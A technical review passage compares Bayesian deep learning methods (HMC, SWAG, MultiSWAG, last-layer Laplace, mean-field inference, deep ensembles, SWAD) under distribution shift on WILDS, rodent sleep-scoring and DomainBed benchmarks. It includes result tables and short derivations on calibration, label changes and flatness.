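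Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, used the same ResNet-20 design as the 2021 HMC study and tested it on shifted images. Their sampler writes each weight matrix as a product of several matrices, which makes successive samples more varied. When they started it from an HMC checkpoint, its predictions were almost as diverse as HMC's. Compared with the standard small-batch sampler, it cut the error rate from 13.3% to 12.1% on CIFAR-10, from 30.6% to 28.7% on STL-10, a different photo collection, and from 29.2% to 28.7% on corrupted images. The last gain is smaller than the spread between runs (0.8 points), so the more varied samples did not clearly help on corruptions. The comparison includes no MAP network or ensemble, so it is unclear whether this sampler avoids HMC's failure under covariate shift.

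In their experiments, adding random crops and flips, with $T = 0.01$, cut the standard sampler's error on clean CIFAR-10 from 13.3% to 7.1%. This reduction is as large as HMC's gain over ordinary training in the 2021 study, which used no augmentation. HMC's advantage on clean images may therefore be smaller against a well-trained ordinary network.

### Networks with pretrained layers

Domain generalisation methods mostly start from pretrained networks, and Xiao and colleagues made only the last two layers Bayesian. The two 2021 HMC papers tested only networks trained from scratch with every layer Bayesian. The closest result is in an appendix by Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues on dead neurons, which output zero for every training input. Given the weights of the earlier layers, the weights leaving a dead neuron keep their prior distribution, just like those attached to a dead pixel. The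 rest of this argument is inference from that result.

If the pretrained layers are fixed, their features are the inputs of a small Bayesian network, so the dead-pixel argument also applies to them. If a feature is zero on photos, paintings and cartoons but active on sketches, its weights would keep their prior and add random values to the outputs for sketches. An invariance penalty would not help, because a feature that is always zero on the source domains is invariant across them, and its weights do not affect the penalty.

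The harm should depend on the number of Bayesian layers. If only the classifier is Bayesian, the unused weights add noise with the same distribution to every class score. The class with the highest noise-free score still has the highest average probability, so enough samples give the same label with lower confidence. That might even improve calibration on a sketch from an unseen domain. With two Bayesian layers, as in Xiao and colleagues' method, noise from the lower layer passes through the classifier and affects some classes more than others, so labels can change. Their mean-field approximation should protect against linear dependencies between features but not against silent features. Their prior offers little protection either, since half of its probability is in a component with a standard deviation of 1.5.

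The PACS ablation suggests the effect was small there, because Bayesian layers raised accuracy on all four styles. One possible reason is that a ResNet averages each feature over the whole image, and few features are likely to stay at zero across thousands of varied images. Shen and colleagues' Bayesian network was protected differently. Its prior came from a network trained in the ordinary way, so its unused weights would stay near that network's values, which fits its near-tie with ERM. A direct test would measure which features hardly vary on the source domains, set the Bayesian weights along those directions to zero, and check whether accuracy on the target domain rises.

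## Tests on natural shifts: WILDS and sleep scoring

Near-exact posterior sampling did badly on artificially corrupted images, but a deployed classifier is more likely to receive data from a new camera, laboratory or user. Research on Bayesian approximations under shift largely goes back to *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia and colleagues, 2019), which found that deep ensembles performed best on shifted data and variational inference performed worst. Two later studies covered natural shifts and more methods. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) tested image and text models on data from real applications. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers of rodent sleep.

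### The WILDS datasets

Seligmann and colleagues took their tasks from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets. It includes only datasets on which models trained in the ordinary way did much worse on shifted data than on familiar data. Some datasets test models on new domains, while others use domains that also appear in training and score the model by its accuracy on the worst one. For example, one classifier of satellite images was 55.3% accurate in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. Koh and colleagues also tried existing methods for handling distribution shift, but the gap between familiar and shifted data remained.

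Seligmann and colleagues used six of the ten datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Shift | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Identify one of 182 animal species | New camera locations | Macro F1 |
| FMoW | Identify one of 62 kinds of building or land use from satellite images | Different years | Accuracy in the worst region |
| RxRx1 | Identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell received | New laboratory batches | Accuracy |
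| PovertyMap | Estimate the wealth of an area from satellite images | New countries | Correlation, the lower of urban and rural |
| CivilComments | Decide whether an online comment is toxic | Comments that mention particular demographic groups | Accuracy in the worst group |
| Amazon | Predict the star rating of a review | New reviewers | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |

The F1 score of a class combines the share of its members that the classifier finds with the share of the classifier's predictions of that class that are right. Macro F1 is the unweighted average over classes, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

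Seligmann and colleagues also tried Camelyon17, where the task is to find tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital. They set it aside because most of the lost accuracy came from batch normalisation, which rescales each feature by its mean and variance. At test time, networks normally use running averages of the mean and variance from training. Computing both from each batch of test images instead removed the gap between hospitals.

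They also used test-batch statistics in their other experiments, so their image classifiers used some information about the shifted domain, which strict domain generalisation does not allow. The MAP network had the same advantage, so the comparisons between methods are still fair.

### SWAG and the ensembles

Seligmann and colleagues compared MAP, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference, several newer variational methods, the Laplace approximation and SWAG. For most of these methods, they also built an ensemble of four or five separately trained networks. An ensemble of MAP networks is an ordinary deep ensemble, and an ensemble of SWAG networks is called MultiSWAG.

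SWAG's Gaussian is centred on the average of the weight settings that it records late in training. Its covariance is

$$\Sigma = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Sigma_{\text{diag}} + \Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}\right),$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ contains the variance of each weight over the recorded settings, and $\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}$ is the covariance matrix of the last few settings. Both terms include each weight's own variance, so halving their sum counts it about once. The low-rank term lets weights vary together, but the halving also halves those covariances. The Gaussian still describes only one basin. MultiSWAG fits one Gaussian in each of several basins and averages the predictions of weights drawn from all of them.

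For every task except PovertyMap, the networks started from pretrained weights. The variational methods and the Laplace approximation then put a distribution on the last layers only. Ensemble members all started from the same pretrained network and initially differed only in their new last layers, so they were less independent than members of a standard deep ensemble.

### Image classifiers

The table gives the score on shifted data and, in brackets, the calibration error on the same images, both as percentages. The last-layer Laplace results come later.

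| Method | iWildCam | FMoW, worst region | RxRx1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 28.0 (14.0) | 31.0 (52.6) | 8.3 (26.2) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 27.4 (13.8) | 30.7 (52.0) | 8.3 (28.8) |
| SWAG | 30.2 (11.7) | 30.8 (50.1) | 8.6 (30.1) |
| Mean-field, last layer | 28.2 (9.7) | 30.6 (44.8) | 3.8 (4.5) |
| Deep ensemble | 31.2 (1.9) | 34.2 (27.1) | 12.2 (7.1) |
| Ensemble with dropout | 31.6 (1.4) | 35.3 (25.3) | 12.1 (8.1) |
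| MultiSWAG | 33.7 (3.3) | 33.8 (27.0) | 12.6 (8.5) |

Methods that stay in one basin were about as accurate as MAP, except that SWAG gained two points on iWildCam and mean-field inference lost more than half of its accuracy on RxRx1. Deep ensembles gained between 3.2 and 3.9 points on all three datasets. These gains are large and consistent, even though the reported intervals are too narrow. Seligmann and colleagues built the ensembles from the same six networks, leaving out a different one each time, so the ensembles shared most of their members.

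Seligmann and colleagues also computed a signed calibration error, which is negative when confidence exceeds accuracy, to tell overconfidence from underconfidence. MAP was overconfident on all three datasets. In the worst FMoW region, its accuracy was 31% and its average confidence about 84%. The deep ensemble's average confidence there was about 61%, which is better but still far too high.

Averaging over basins mostly lowers confidence, so it improves calibration only when confidence is too high. On unshifted CIFAR-10 images, the deep ensemble was almost perfectly calibrated, with an error of one point, while MultiSWAG was underconfident by ten points. A poor classifier can also have a low calibration error. Mean-field inference has the lowest calibration error in the RxRx1 column because its confidence was low on nearly every prediction and it was wrong 96% of the time.

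On PovertyMap, the deep ensemble's predictions had a correlation of 0.52 with measured wealth, compared with 0.49 for MAP, but each figure has an interval of about ±0.07. The ensemble was also better calibrated, though still clearly overconfident.

Seligmann and colleagues' finding that ensembles were less accurate than single networks on familiar iWildCam cameras looks like a mistake. In their detailed results, most ensembles have nearly the same figures for familiar and new cameras. The deep ensemble, for example, has 75.2% accuracy on both, whereas a single network falls from 81.3% on familiar cameras to 70.8% on new ones. The ensemble of Laplace networks, whose two figures differ, reached 83.6% on familiar cameras. The familiar-camera figures for the other ensembles are probably copies of the new-camera ones.

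### Text classifiers

Both text tasks used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. The ranking of methods changed completely. The table again gives the score on shifted data, with calibration error in brackets.

| Method | CivilComments, worst group | Amazon, 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| MAP | 42.0 (35.3) | 45.3 (6.7) |
| SWAG | 44.8 (19.7) | 43.6 (3.2) |
| Mean-field, last layers | 53.7 (36.2) | 52.7 (15.4) |
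| Deep ensemble | 41.9 (34.9) | 45.3 (5.8) |
| MultiSWAG | 42.9 (18.3) | 44.3 (4.0) |

(The Amazon calibration errors cover all new reviewers.)

Deep ensembles did not help on the text classification tasks. Seligmann and colleagues suspected that the ensemble members, which start close together, all ended in the same basin of the loss. That can't be the whole explanation, because the image classifiers also started from shared pretrained weights, and ensembling did help them. Something about the language model or the tasks must matter too. For domain generalisation with newer backbones such as CLIP, it is therefore unclear whether an ensemble of fine-tuned copies would behave like the image classifiers or the text classifiers.

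Mean-field inference gained 11.7 points on CivilComments and 7.4 on Amazon. Rank-1 variational inference, which puts its distributions on two vectors per layer instead of every weight, gained 12.0 and 7.4. Other results make it doubtful that these gains reflect weight uncertainty or robustness to shift. On Amazon, average accuracy rose by 5.2 points on familiar reviewers (67.8% to 73.0%) but only 4.0 points on new ones (65.5% to 69.5%), so the gap between them widened. A third variational method, which uses the same kind of independent Gaussians as mean-field inference but a different training procedure, scored 45.8% at the 10th percentile, almost the same as MAP. The MAP baseline may also have been too heavily regularised, since reducing its weight decay improved its accuracy on CivilComments, though not to the level of mean-field inference.

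Calibration showed the opposite pattern. Mean-field inference more than doubled the calibration error on Amazon, where it was overconfident. SWAG was the least confident of the single-basin methods, which helped its calibration for the worst group on CivilComments. But over all comments, its accuracy fell from 91.6% to 87.7% and its calibration error rose from 1.2 to 15.2.

*Beyond Deep Ensembles* concludes that applying Bayesian methods to the last layers of pretrained models significantly improves accuracy and calibration under shift. The evidence for the accuracy gain comes from the text tasks. On the three image classification tasks, mean-field last layers gained 0.2 points on one and lost 0.4 and 4.5 points on the others.

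Seligmann and colleagues also compared each method's predictions with those of HMC on CIFAR-10-C. At the strongest corruption level, an ensemble of variational networks matched HMC most closely but was 65.7% accurate, while the deep ensemble matched it less closely and was 73.3% accurate. HMC was 59.2% accurate. As in the earlier sampling experiments, methods that better approximated the posterior were not reliably more accurate on corrupted images.

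### Sleep scoring across laboratories and species

Sleep scoring means labelling each few seconds of a recording of brain and muscle activity as wake, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. Sørensen and colleagues trained on 169 day-long recordings from ordinary laboratory mice, cut into about 3.5 million labelled windows of four seconds. They tested on 36 recordings from other mice of the same kind, and on five shifted cohorts:

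- 28 recordings from mice with a form of narcolepsy
- two cohorts of ordinary mice from other laboratories, with four and six recordings
- four recordings of mutant mice from another laboratory
- eight recordings of rats from another laboratory

The four cohorts from other laboratories also differed from the training data in the position of the second electrode, which was on the brain's surface instead of deep inside it, and in who had labelled the data. There are no universal rules for scoring rodent sleep, so the relation between signal and label probably changed as well, which would mean this is not pure covariate shift.

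They used two networks, both starting from random weights. U-Sleep, a convolutional network that they adapted from human sleep scoring, has about 0.87 million parameters. CNN-GRU, which combines a convolutional network with a recurrent layer that tracks the order of the windows, has about 1.27 million. For each network they compared MAP with nine approximations. Six of these were last-layer Laplace, mean-field inference, SWAG, the small-batch sampler SGLD, deep ensembles and MultiSWAG. The ensembles had ten members. The next section covers the other three methods, which rely on weight noise or weight averaging.

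The table gives macro F1 in per cent. The shifted figures are averages over the five cohorts, with 95% intervals.

| Method | U-Sleep, familiar | U-Sleep, shifted | CNN-GRU, familiar | CNN-GRU, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 89.7 | 76.0 ±4.4 | 90.5 | 77.1 ±3.2 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 89.7 | 76.0 ±4.4 | 90.5 | 77.1 ±3.2 |
| Mean-field | 90.5 | 79.6 ±2.0 | 90.8 | 77.4 ±3.4 |
| SWAG | 91.7 | 79.2 ±2.8 | 91.8 | 78.8 ±2.2 |
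| SGLD | 91.7 | 80.6 ±1.3 | 91.2 | 78.7 ±1.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.7 | 82.1 ±1.5 | 91.3 | 79.7 ±0.7 |
| MultiSWAG | 91.9 | 82.5 ±0.8 | 91.9 | 78.9 ±0.5 |

On shifted recordings, the best result is 6.5 points above MAP for U-Sleep and 2.6 points above it for CNN-GRU. On familiar recordings, the best gains are 2.2 points for U-Sleep and 1.4 for CNN-GRU. Averaging over weights therefore helped more under shift, but how much more depends on the network. For CNN-GRU, MultiSWAG gained 1.4 points on familiar recordings and 1.8 on shifted ones, a small difference.

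Some of U-Sleep's large gain comes from unreliable training. The interval of ±4.4 points implies that the macro F1 of single MAP networks varied between training runs with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. One bad run has much less effect on an average of ten networks. The intervals for the ensembles are again too narrow, because Sørensen and colleagues drew all the ensembles from one pool of 20 networks.

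Spindle, an older method built for rodent recordings, uses no weight averaging. It runs a convolutional network and then applies a model of how sleep stages follow one another. It reached 79.6% on the shifted cohorts, level with the CNN-GRU ensemble, but its predicted probabilities were much worse.

### Calibration in the sleep study

The log predictive density is the average logarithm of the probability that a classifier gives to the correct label. It is higher when the classifier is accurate and suitably confident. For U-Sleep on the shifted cohorts, it improved from −0.481 with MAP to −0.299 with the deep ensemble, which means that the geometric mean probability of the correct label rose from 62% to 74%. For CNN-GRU, this probability rose from 66% to 71%.

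The calibration error, which measures only the match between confidence and accuracy, improved less consistently:

| Method | U-Sleep, shifted | CNN-GRU, shifted |
|---|---|---|
| MAP | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| Mean-field | 10.0 | 8.2 |
| SWAG | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| MultiSWAG | 4.8 | 7.2 |

For CNN-GRU, MultiSWAG was no better calibrated than MAP by this measure, so its improvement in log predictive density (−0.423 to −0.352) must have another source, such as its higher accuracy. Mean-field inference increased the calibration error for both networks, although it raised U-Sleep's macro F1 by 3.6 points. Mean-field predictions were much less certain than MAP's on familiar recordings too, where the calibration error for U-Sleep was 7.3 points, against 1.7 for MAP.

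Sørensen and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by one constant chosen on validation data. It lowered U-Sleep's calibration error on the shifted cohorts only from 7.7 to 7.2, so a constant fitted to familiar mice evidently does little to correct the network's overconfidence on new ones.

Uncertainty helped with some decisions and not others. When U-Sleep left its least certain windows unlabelled, MultiSWAG had about half as much error as MAP, averaged over all proportions of windows left out. Averaging predictions over several sets of weights also made it easier to tell shifted recordings from familiar ones. But no method consistently improved the detection of windows on which two human scorers disagreed, perhaps because such windows are ambiguous whichever network labels them. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly mixed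 results on ImageNet. A single network was highly competitive at choosing which unshifted test images to leave unlabelled, while deep ensembles were clearly better at detecting images of a very different kind.

### Why a Bayesian last layer can leave every label unchanged

Last-layer Laplace matched MAP to every printed digit in the sleep study. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, describe the method as a way of turning an already trained network into a Bayesian one. It puts a Gaussian around the MAP estimate,

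$$p(w|D) \approx N(w_{\text{MAP}}, \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = \left(\nabla^2_w \mathcal{L}(w_{\text{MAP}})\right)^{-1},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss including weight decay. The matrix of second derivatives measures how sharply the loss curves. Where the loss rises steeply, the data determine the weights well and the Gaussian is narrow. The last-layer version does this for the final layer only and keeps all earlier layers at their MAP values.

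Take a problem with two classes, in which the last layer outputs a single logit $f$ and the probability of the first class is $\sigma(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$. Let $z$ be the fixed features of a test input. Since $f = w^\top z$ is a weighted sum of Gaussian weights, it is itself Gaussian:

$$f \sim N(m, s^2), \qquad m = w_{\text{MAP}}^\top z, \qquad s^2 = z^\top \Sigma z.$$

The averaged prediction is the mean of $\sigma(f)$ over this distribution.

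1. If $m = 0$, every draw $f$ has an equally likely mirror image $-f$. Their probabilities, $\sigma(f)$ and $1 - \sigma(f)$, average one half, so the whole average is exactly one half.
2. Raising $m$ with $s$ fixed raises every draw, and therefore raises the average. Lowering $m$ does the reverse.
3. The average is therefore above one half exactly when $m$ is positive, which is also when the MAP network chooses the first class.

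No value of $s$ can change the label. With $m = 1$ and $s = 2$, for example, the probability drops from 0.73 to 0.65 and the label stays the same. But $s$ can change a decision that uses a different threshold. A moderator who removes comments only when the probability of toxicity exceeds 0.7 would remove this comment under MAP and keep it under the average.

The argument holds only for fixed features and a Gaussian centred on the MAP weights, so it does not cover the Bayesian classifier of Xiao and colleagues, which gained 1.65 points on PACS. They trained that classifier with random weights, which also changes what the layers below it learn, and PACS has seven classes.

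With more than two classes, the result holds if every class score has the same variance and every pair has the same covariance. Otherwise the label can change. Suppose the mean scores in the sleep task are 1 for wake, 0.8 for REM and 0 for non-REM, and only the REM score is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 3:

| | Wake | REM | Non-REM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Average over the last layer | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.15 |

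Averaging switches the label from wake to REM. When the REM score is high, REM takes nearly all the probability, but when it is low, wake and non-REM split the rest. Without non-REM, wake would keep a slight lead, as the two-class argument requires. A class with few training examples may well have a noisier score, so averaging could favour rare classes.

### Last-layer Laplace in practice

The next table shows the results of both studies. Scores use the same metric as above for each dataset, and calibration errors are in brackets.

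| Shifted data | Classes | MAP | Last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, worst group | 2 | 42.0 (35.3) | 42.4 (34.8) |
| Sleep, U-Sleep | 3 | 76.0 (7.7) | 76.0 (7.7) |
| Sleep, CNN-GRU | 3 | 77.1 (7.1) | 77.1 (7.1) |
| Amazon | 5 | 45.3 (6.7) | 45.5 (6.7) |
| CIFAR-10-C, strongest corruption | 10 | 68.9 (21.7) | 69.0 (20.3) |
| FMoW, worst region | 62 | 31.0 (52.6) | 21.2 (59.0) |
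| iWildCam | 182 | 28.0 (14.0) | 27.0 (5.3) |
| RxRx1 | 1,139 | 8.3 (26.2) | 1.0 (9.9) |

With up to ten classes, scores change by less than half a point. The small difference on CivilComments is compatible with the two-class argument, because Seligmann and colleagues averaged only ten weight samples per prediction, and the average of so few samples can fall on the wrong side of one half when the logit is close to zero.

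The two-class argument explains why the labels didn't change, but not why confidence didn't, so it can't account for the identical calibration errors in the sleep study. The Gaussian was probably too narrow to noticeably change the predictions. The weight decay that worked best for U-Sleep corresponds to a prior with a standard deviation of about 0.01 per weight, and the 3.5 million labels could only narrow the Laplace approximation further. Even so, for CNN-GRU, the tiny differences between sampled last layers separated shifted recordings from familiar ones slightly better than the overall uncertainty of the predictions did.

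Last-layer Laplace can greatly reduce accuracy when there are many classes. On RxRx1, accuracy rose from 1.0% with ten samples to 6.1% with 100, so sampling noise caused much of the loss. With 1,139 classes, noise is likely to give some wrong class the highest score in each draw, and ten draws are too few to average this out. On FMoW, 100 samples made no difference and 1,000 raised accuracy only to 24.3%, which suggests that the approximation was poor. Seligmann and colleagues noted that Daxberger and colleagues had obtained better WILDS results with the method, and thought this was probably because Daxberger's group started from networks already trained on the WILDS data. The method worked as intended only on iWildCam, where it cut the calibration error by more than half and lowered macro F1 by one point.

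### Spreading out within each basin

A deep ensemble uses a single point in each basin, while MultiSWAG samples around each point. The next table separates the two steps, in points of each dataset's score on shifted data:

| Shifted data | Deep ensemble minus MAP | MultiSWAG minus deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | +3.2 | +2.5 |
| FMoW | +3.2 | −0.4 |
| RxRx1 | +3.9 | +0.4 |
| CivilComments | −0.1 | +1.0 |
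| Amazon | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Sleep, U-Sleep | +6.1 | +0.4 |
| Sleep, CNN-GRU | +2.6 | −0.8 |

Most of the gain comes from using several basins. Sampling within them clearly improves results only on iWildCam, and elsewhere it sometimes helps and sometimes hurts.

Sørensen and colleagues cite *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn and colleagues, 2025), which found that this second step, adding local structure to the members of an ensemble, can improve performance on shifted data and reduce it on familiar data. The sleep results do not follow that pattern. With CNN-GRU, MultiSWAG beat the deep ensemble on familiar recordings (91.9% against 91.3%) and lost to it on shifted ones. With U-Sleep, it was slightly ahead on both. MultiSWAG had the best average rank when Sørensen and colleagues ranked all methods in the sleep study by log predictive density on each cohort, so the extra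 samples may improve predicted probabilities more reliably than predicted labels.

MultiSWAG trains ten networks, which takes ten times as long as training one, and then draws 30 weight samples from each, for 300 predictions per input. A single SWAG network takes about as much computation to train as a MAP network, and it gained 3.2 points for U-Sleep and 1.7 for CNN-GRU on shifted recordings.

### No invariance penalty in either study

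Neither study trained a network with an invariance penalty. Seligmann and colleagues ignored the domain labels that come with WILDS because they wanted to compare approximations to the same posterior. They compared their scores with the public WILDS leaderboard and concluded that Bayesian methods often match or beat methods designed for shifted data, such as IRM and Fish. This is weak evidence about invariance penalties, because other researchers submitted the leaderboard results with their own tuning, and the leaderboard networks may not have used statistics from the test batches.

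Sørensen and colleagues had one source cohort, with no obvious domains for an invariance penalty to compare, but its recordings came from several research studies at one company. Treating each study as a source domain would have let them test CORAL or V-REx, alone and inside a deep ensemble, on the same five cohorts.

### Rankings that reverse

Mean-field inference was among the best methods on the WILDS text tasks but among the worst on RxRx1. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* that rankings can also reverse on a single dataset when only the amount of training data changes. They compared six methods on five small regression problems, with 30 to 500 training examples and no domain shift. For each problem and training size, they drew 50 random training sets, trained every method on each, and estimated the probability that one method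 has a lower average error than another.

For Monte Carlo dropout against deep ensembles, the probability that dropout is better was as follows:

| Dataset | 50 examples | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency of buildings | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – |
| Strength of concrete | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Robot arm movement | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Resistance of yachts | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |

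On the energy data, dropout is the better choice with 50 examples and the ensemble is better with 200. On the yacht data, the ensemble is better with 50 or more examples.

A real difference can also be hard to see in one experiment. On a synthetic dataset with 50 examples, Zhan and colleagues were practically certain that dropout was better on average, but it would have come out ahead in a single new experiment only 72% of the time. They tested small networks on regression problems, so the size of the effect may differ for image classifiers. Still, their result is a reason to distrust a ranking based on one benchmark and a few training runs, as in the PACS ablation, where uncertainty and deterministic invariance differed by 0.15 points.

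The sleep study has plenty of training data but little test data. Two of the five shifted cohorts have only four recordings each, and each cohort counts equally in the average. The published intervals cover variation between training runs on the same animals, but not the variation that would come from recording different animals.

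## Training with weight noise and averaging weights

The 3.26-point gain from weight uncertainty in the PACS ablation may come from the noise added to the weights in training rather than from averaging predictions at test time. If so, a single deterministic network could achieve the same gain.

### What weight noise adds to the loss

Let $L(w)$ be the training loss at the mean weights $w$. Add independent Gaussian noise $\epsilon_i$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each weight and expand the loss to second order:

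$$L(w+\epsilon) \approx L(w) + \sum_i \epsilon_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \epsilon_i \epsilon_j \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i \partial w_j}.$$

Now average over the noise. The first-order terms vanish because the noise has mean zero. The second-order terms with $i \neq j$ vanish because the noise values are independent, and each $\epsilon_i^2$ averages $\sigma^2$. That leaves

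$$\mathbb{E}[L(w+\epsilon)] \approx L(w) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i^2}.$$

The expected loss is the ordinary loss plus half the noise variance times the sum of the curvatures.

Suppose a one-weight network has two minima, one with curvature 1 and the other with curvature 100. Weight noise with standard deviation 0.1 raises the expected loss by ½ × 0.01 × 1 = 0.005 at the flat minimum and by ½ × 0.01 × 100 = 0.5 at the sharp one. Training on the noisy loss therefore favours the flat minimum unless the sharp one's ordinary loss is at least 0.495 lower. Within a single perfectly quadratic basin, the curvature is the same everywhere, so the noise adds a constant and does not change the best mean weights.

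Variational gradient descent uses only this effect during training. It keeps the noise at one fixed width for all weights and learns only the means. Sørensen and colleagues point out that, up to a constant, its objective is the MAP loss averaged over weight noise. After training, a user can predict with the mean weights alone or average the predictions of noisy copies.

### When flatness should help on a new domain

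Suppose the loss on the target domain has the same shape as the loss on the source domains, but its minimum lies 0.1 away in weight space. At the source minimum, the target loss is 0.005 above its lowest value if the curvature is 1, and 0.5 above it if the curvature is 100. Flatness should therefore help when a new domain shifts the loss surface slightly.

Training with weight noise or averaging weights should not help when a cue's correlation with the label reverses between training and test. The weights of a network that classifies Colored MNIST by colour can lie in a wide, flat region, where small perturbations still give a classifier that uses colour.

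Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, proved a bound that links flatness to target loss. It assumes that one labelling function holds in every domain and that the loss lies between 0 and 1. The target loss is then less than the sum of three terms:

- the worst source loss within a distance $\gamma$ of the weights
- half the average divergence between each source domain and the target
- a term for the limited number of training examples.

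The divergence is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that two domains give to the same set of images, so it can reach 2. Hardly any image could be both a photo and a sketch, so the divergence between those two domains is close to 2. The bound includes half the divergence, which is then close to 1, the largest possible loss, so the bound is almost uninformative. The divergence also does not depend on the weights, so a flatter minimum cannot reduce it.

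Another objection is that flatness depends on how the network is parameterised. Take a network with two weights, $w_2 \max(0, w_1 x)$, and one training example with input 1 and correct output 1. With the loss ½(output − 1)², the sum of the curvatures at any perfect fit is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$:

| Weights | Output for positive $x$ | Sum of curvatures | Cost of noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | $x$ | 2 | 0.01 |
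| 10 and 0.1 | $x$ | 100.01 | 0.50 |

The two settings give the same output for every input, so they have the same accuracy on every domain, yet one is fifty times as sharp. Comparing flatness is more meaningful between networks that started from the same weights and trained in similar ways, because their weights are then on similar scales. Learned noise widths also weaken the objection. If the noise scales with the weights, to 1 and 0.01 in the second row, it raises the loss by 0.01 again.

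### SWAD

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) looks for flat regions of the loss without adding noise to the weights. It continues training at a fairly high learning rate, records the weights every few epochs and averages them into one network. If training alternates between two points 0.1 on either side of a minimum with curvature 100, the loss at each point is 0.5 above the minimum, and averaging the two points gives the minimum itself.

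Cha and colleagues saw two problems with SWA for domain generalisation. Training is short, so there are few weight settings to average, and small datasets such as PACS overfit within a few epochs, so late settings may be poor. Their method, SWAD, works as follows:

1. Train by ERM at a constant learning rate, checking the loss on held-back source images at regular intervals.
2. Start averaging when that loss first stops falling for three checks.
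3. Add the weights from every training step to the average.
4. Stop when the loss has stayed above its starting level by 20% (on VLCS) or 30% (on the other datasets) for six checks.

The result is one deterministic network, and the choice of when to start and stop uses no target images.

Cha and colleagues tested SWAD on five DomainBed datasets with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, using DomainBed's data splits and three runs. They changed the protocol by searching fewer hyperparameter settings, with 396 training runs per algorithm instead of about 4,142, and by training three times as long on DomainNet. The table gives target accuracy in per cent.

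| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, DomainBed's figures | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| ERM, rerun | 84.2 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 47.8 | 44.0 | 64.2 |
| CORAL, DomainBed's figures | 86.2 | 78.8 | 68.7 | 47.6 | 41.5 | 64.5 |
| SWA | 86.9 | 76.6 | 69.3 | 49.2 | 45.9 | 65.6 |
| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
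| CORAL with SWAD | 88.3 | 78.9 | 71.3 | 51.0 | 46.8 | 67.3 |

Cha and colleagues reported that SWAD gained 3.6 points over ERM, but the gain is 2.7 points against their own rerun of ERM. The comparison with CORAL is also biased towards SWAD, because CORAL was trained for less time on DomainNet. On the other four datasets, SWAD's lead over CORAL falls from 2.4 points to 1.6, which is still more than any penalty in DomainBed gained over ERM under the benchmark's standard selection rule.

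CORAL gained 1.2 points over ERM by itself but only 0.4 when added to SWAD. Similarly, the gains from weight uncertainty and the invariance penalty overlapped in the PACS ablation. SWAD beat the rerun ERM on PACS by 3.9 points, which is about as large as the gain from Bayesian layers in that ablation, although the networks differ.

Shen and colleagues' deterministic PTG-Lite, which averages the weights of one network per domain, reached 71.5% with a ResNet-50 on the first four datasets. SWAD reached a mean of 72.0% on the same datasets by averaging weights along a single ERM run. The tuning differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that weight averaging could account for much of PTG-Lite's gain.

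Combining weights has also helped with newer backbones, as in the CLIP merging method described earlier.

### Is flatness the reason?

SWAD found flatter minima. On PACS, Cha and colleagues measured how much the loss rose at a fixed distance from each solution, averaged over 100 random directions, and it rose least for SWAD. In their plots for both source and target data, ERM's solutions lay near the edge of a low-loss region and the averaged weights lay near its centre.

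Better accuracy on the source domains does not explain the gain. CutMix, which trains on images patched together from two others, reached 97.6% on held-out PACS source images, almost the same as SWAD's 97.7%. On the target styles it scored 83.8%, below ERM's 85.3%, while SWAD scored 87.1%. (These runs held back an extra fifth of the source images, so the figures are slightly lower than in the table above.)

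Results for sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) fit the flatness account less well. SAM minimises the worst loss near the current weights, and its solutions were flatter on average than ERM's. But its gain on PACS was not statistically significant, and its average accuracy over the five datasets was 64.5%, compared with 64.2% for the rerun ERM. Adding SAM to SWAD lowered SWAD's average from 66.9% to 65.5%. Cha and colleagues suggested that SAM reduces the variety of weights along the training path, so averaging them helps less.

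Under that explanation, the gain comes more from the variety of the averaged networks than from the flatness of the result. To first order, the output of a network with averaged weights equals the average of the individual networks' outputs, so SWAD may work partly as an ensemble that takes little compute. The choice of averaging window also matters. Across PACS and VLCS, plain SWA scored 81.6%. Recording the weights at every step raised this to 81.7%, choosing the window from the validation loss raised it to 82.2%, and doing both raised it to 83.0%.

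SWAD needs no domain labels, so it also works with one source domain. On ImageNet, it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.5% to 77.0% on ordinary test images and from 36.7% to 38.8% on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of the same classes.

### Noise at the edge of stability

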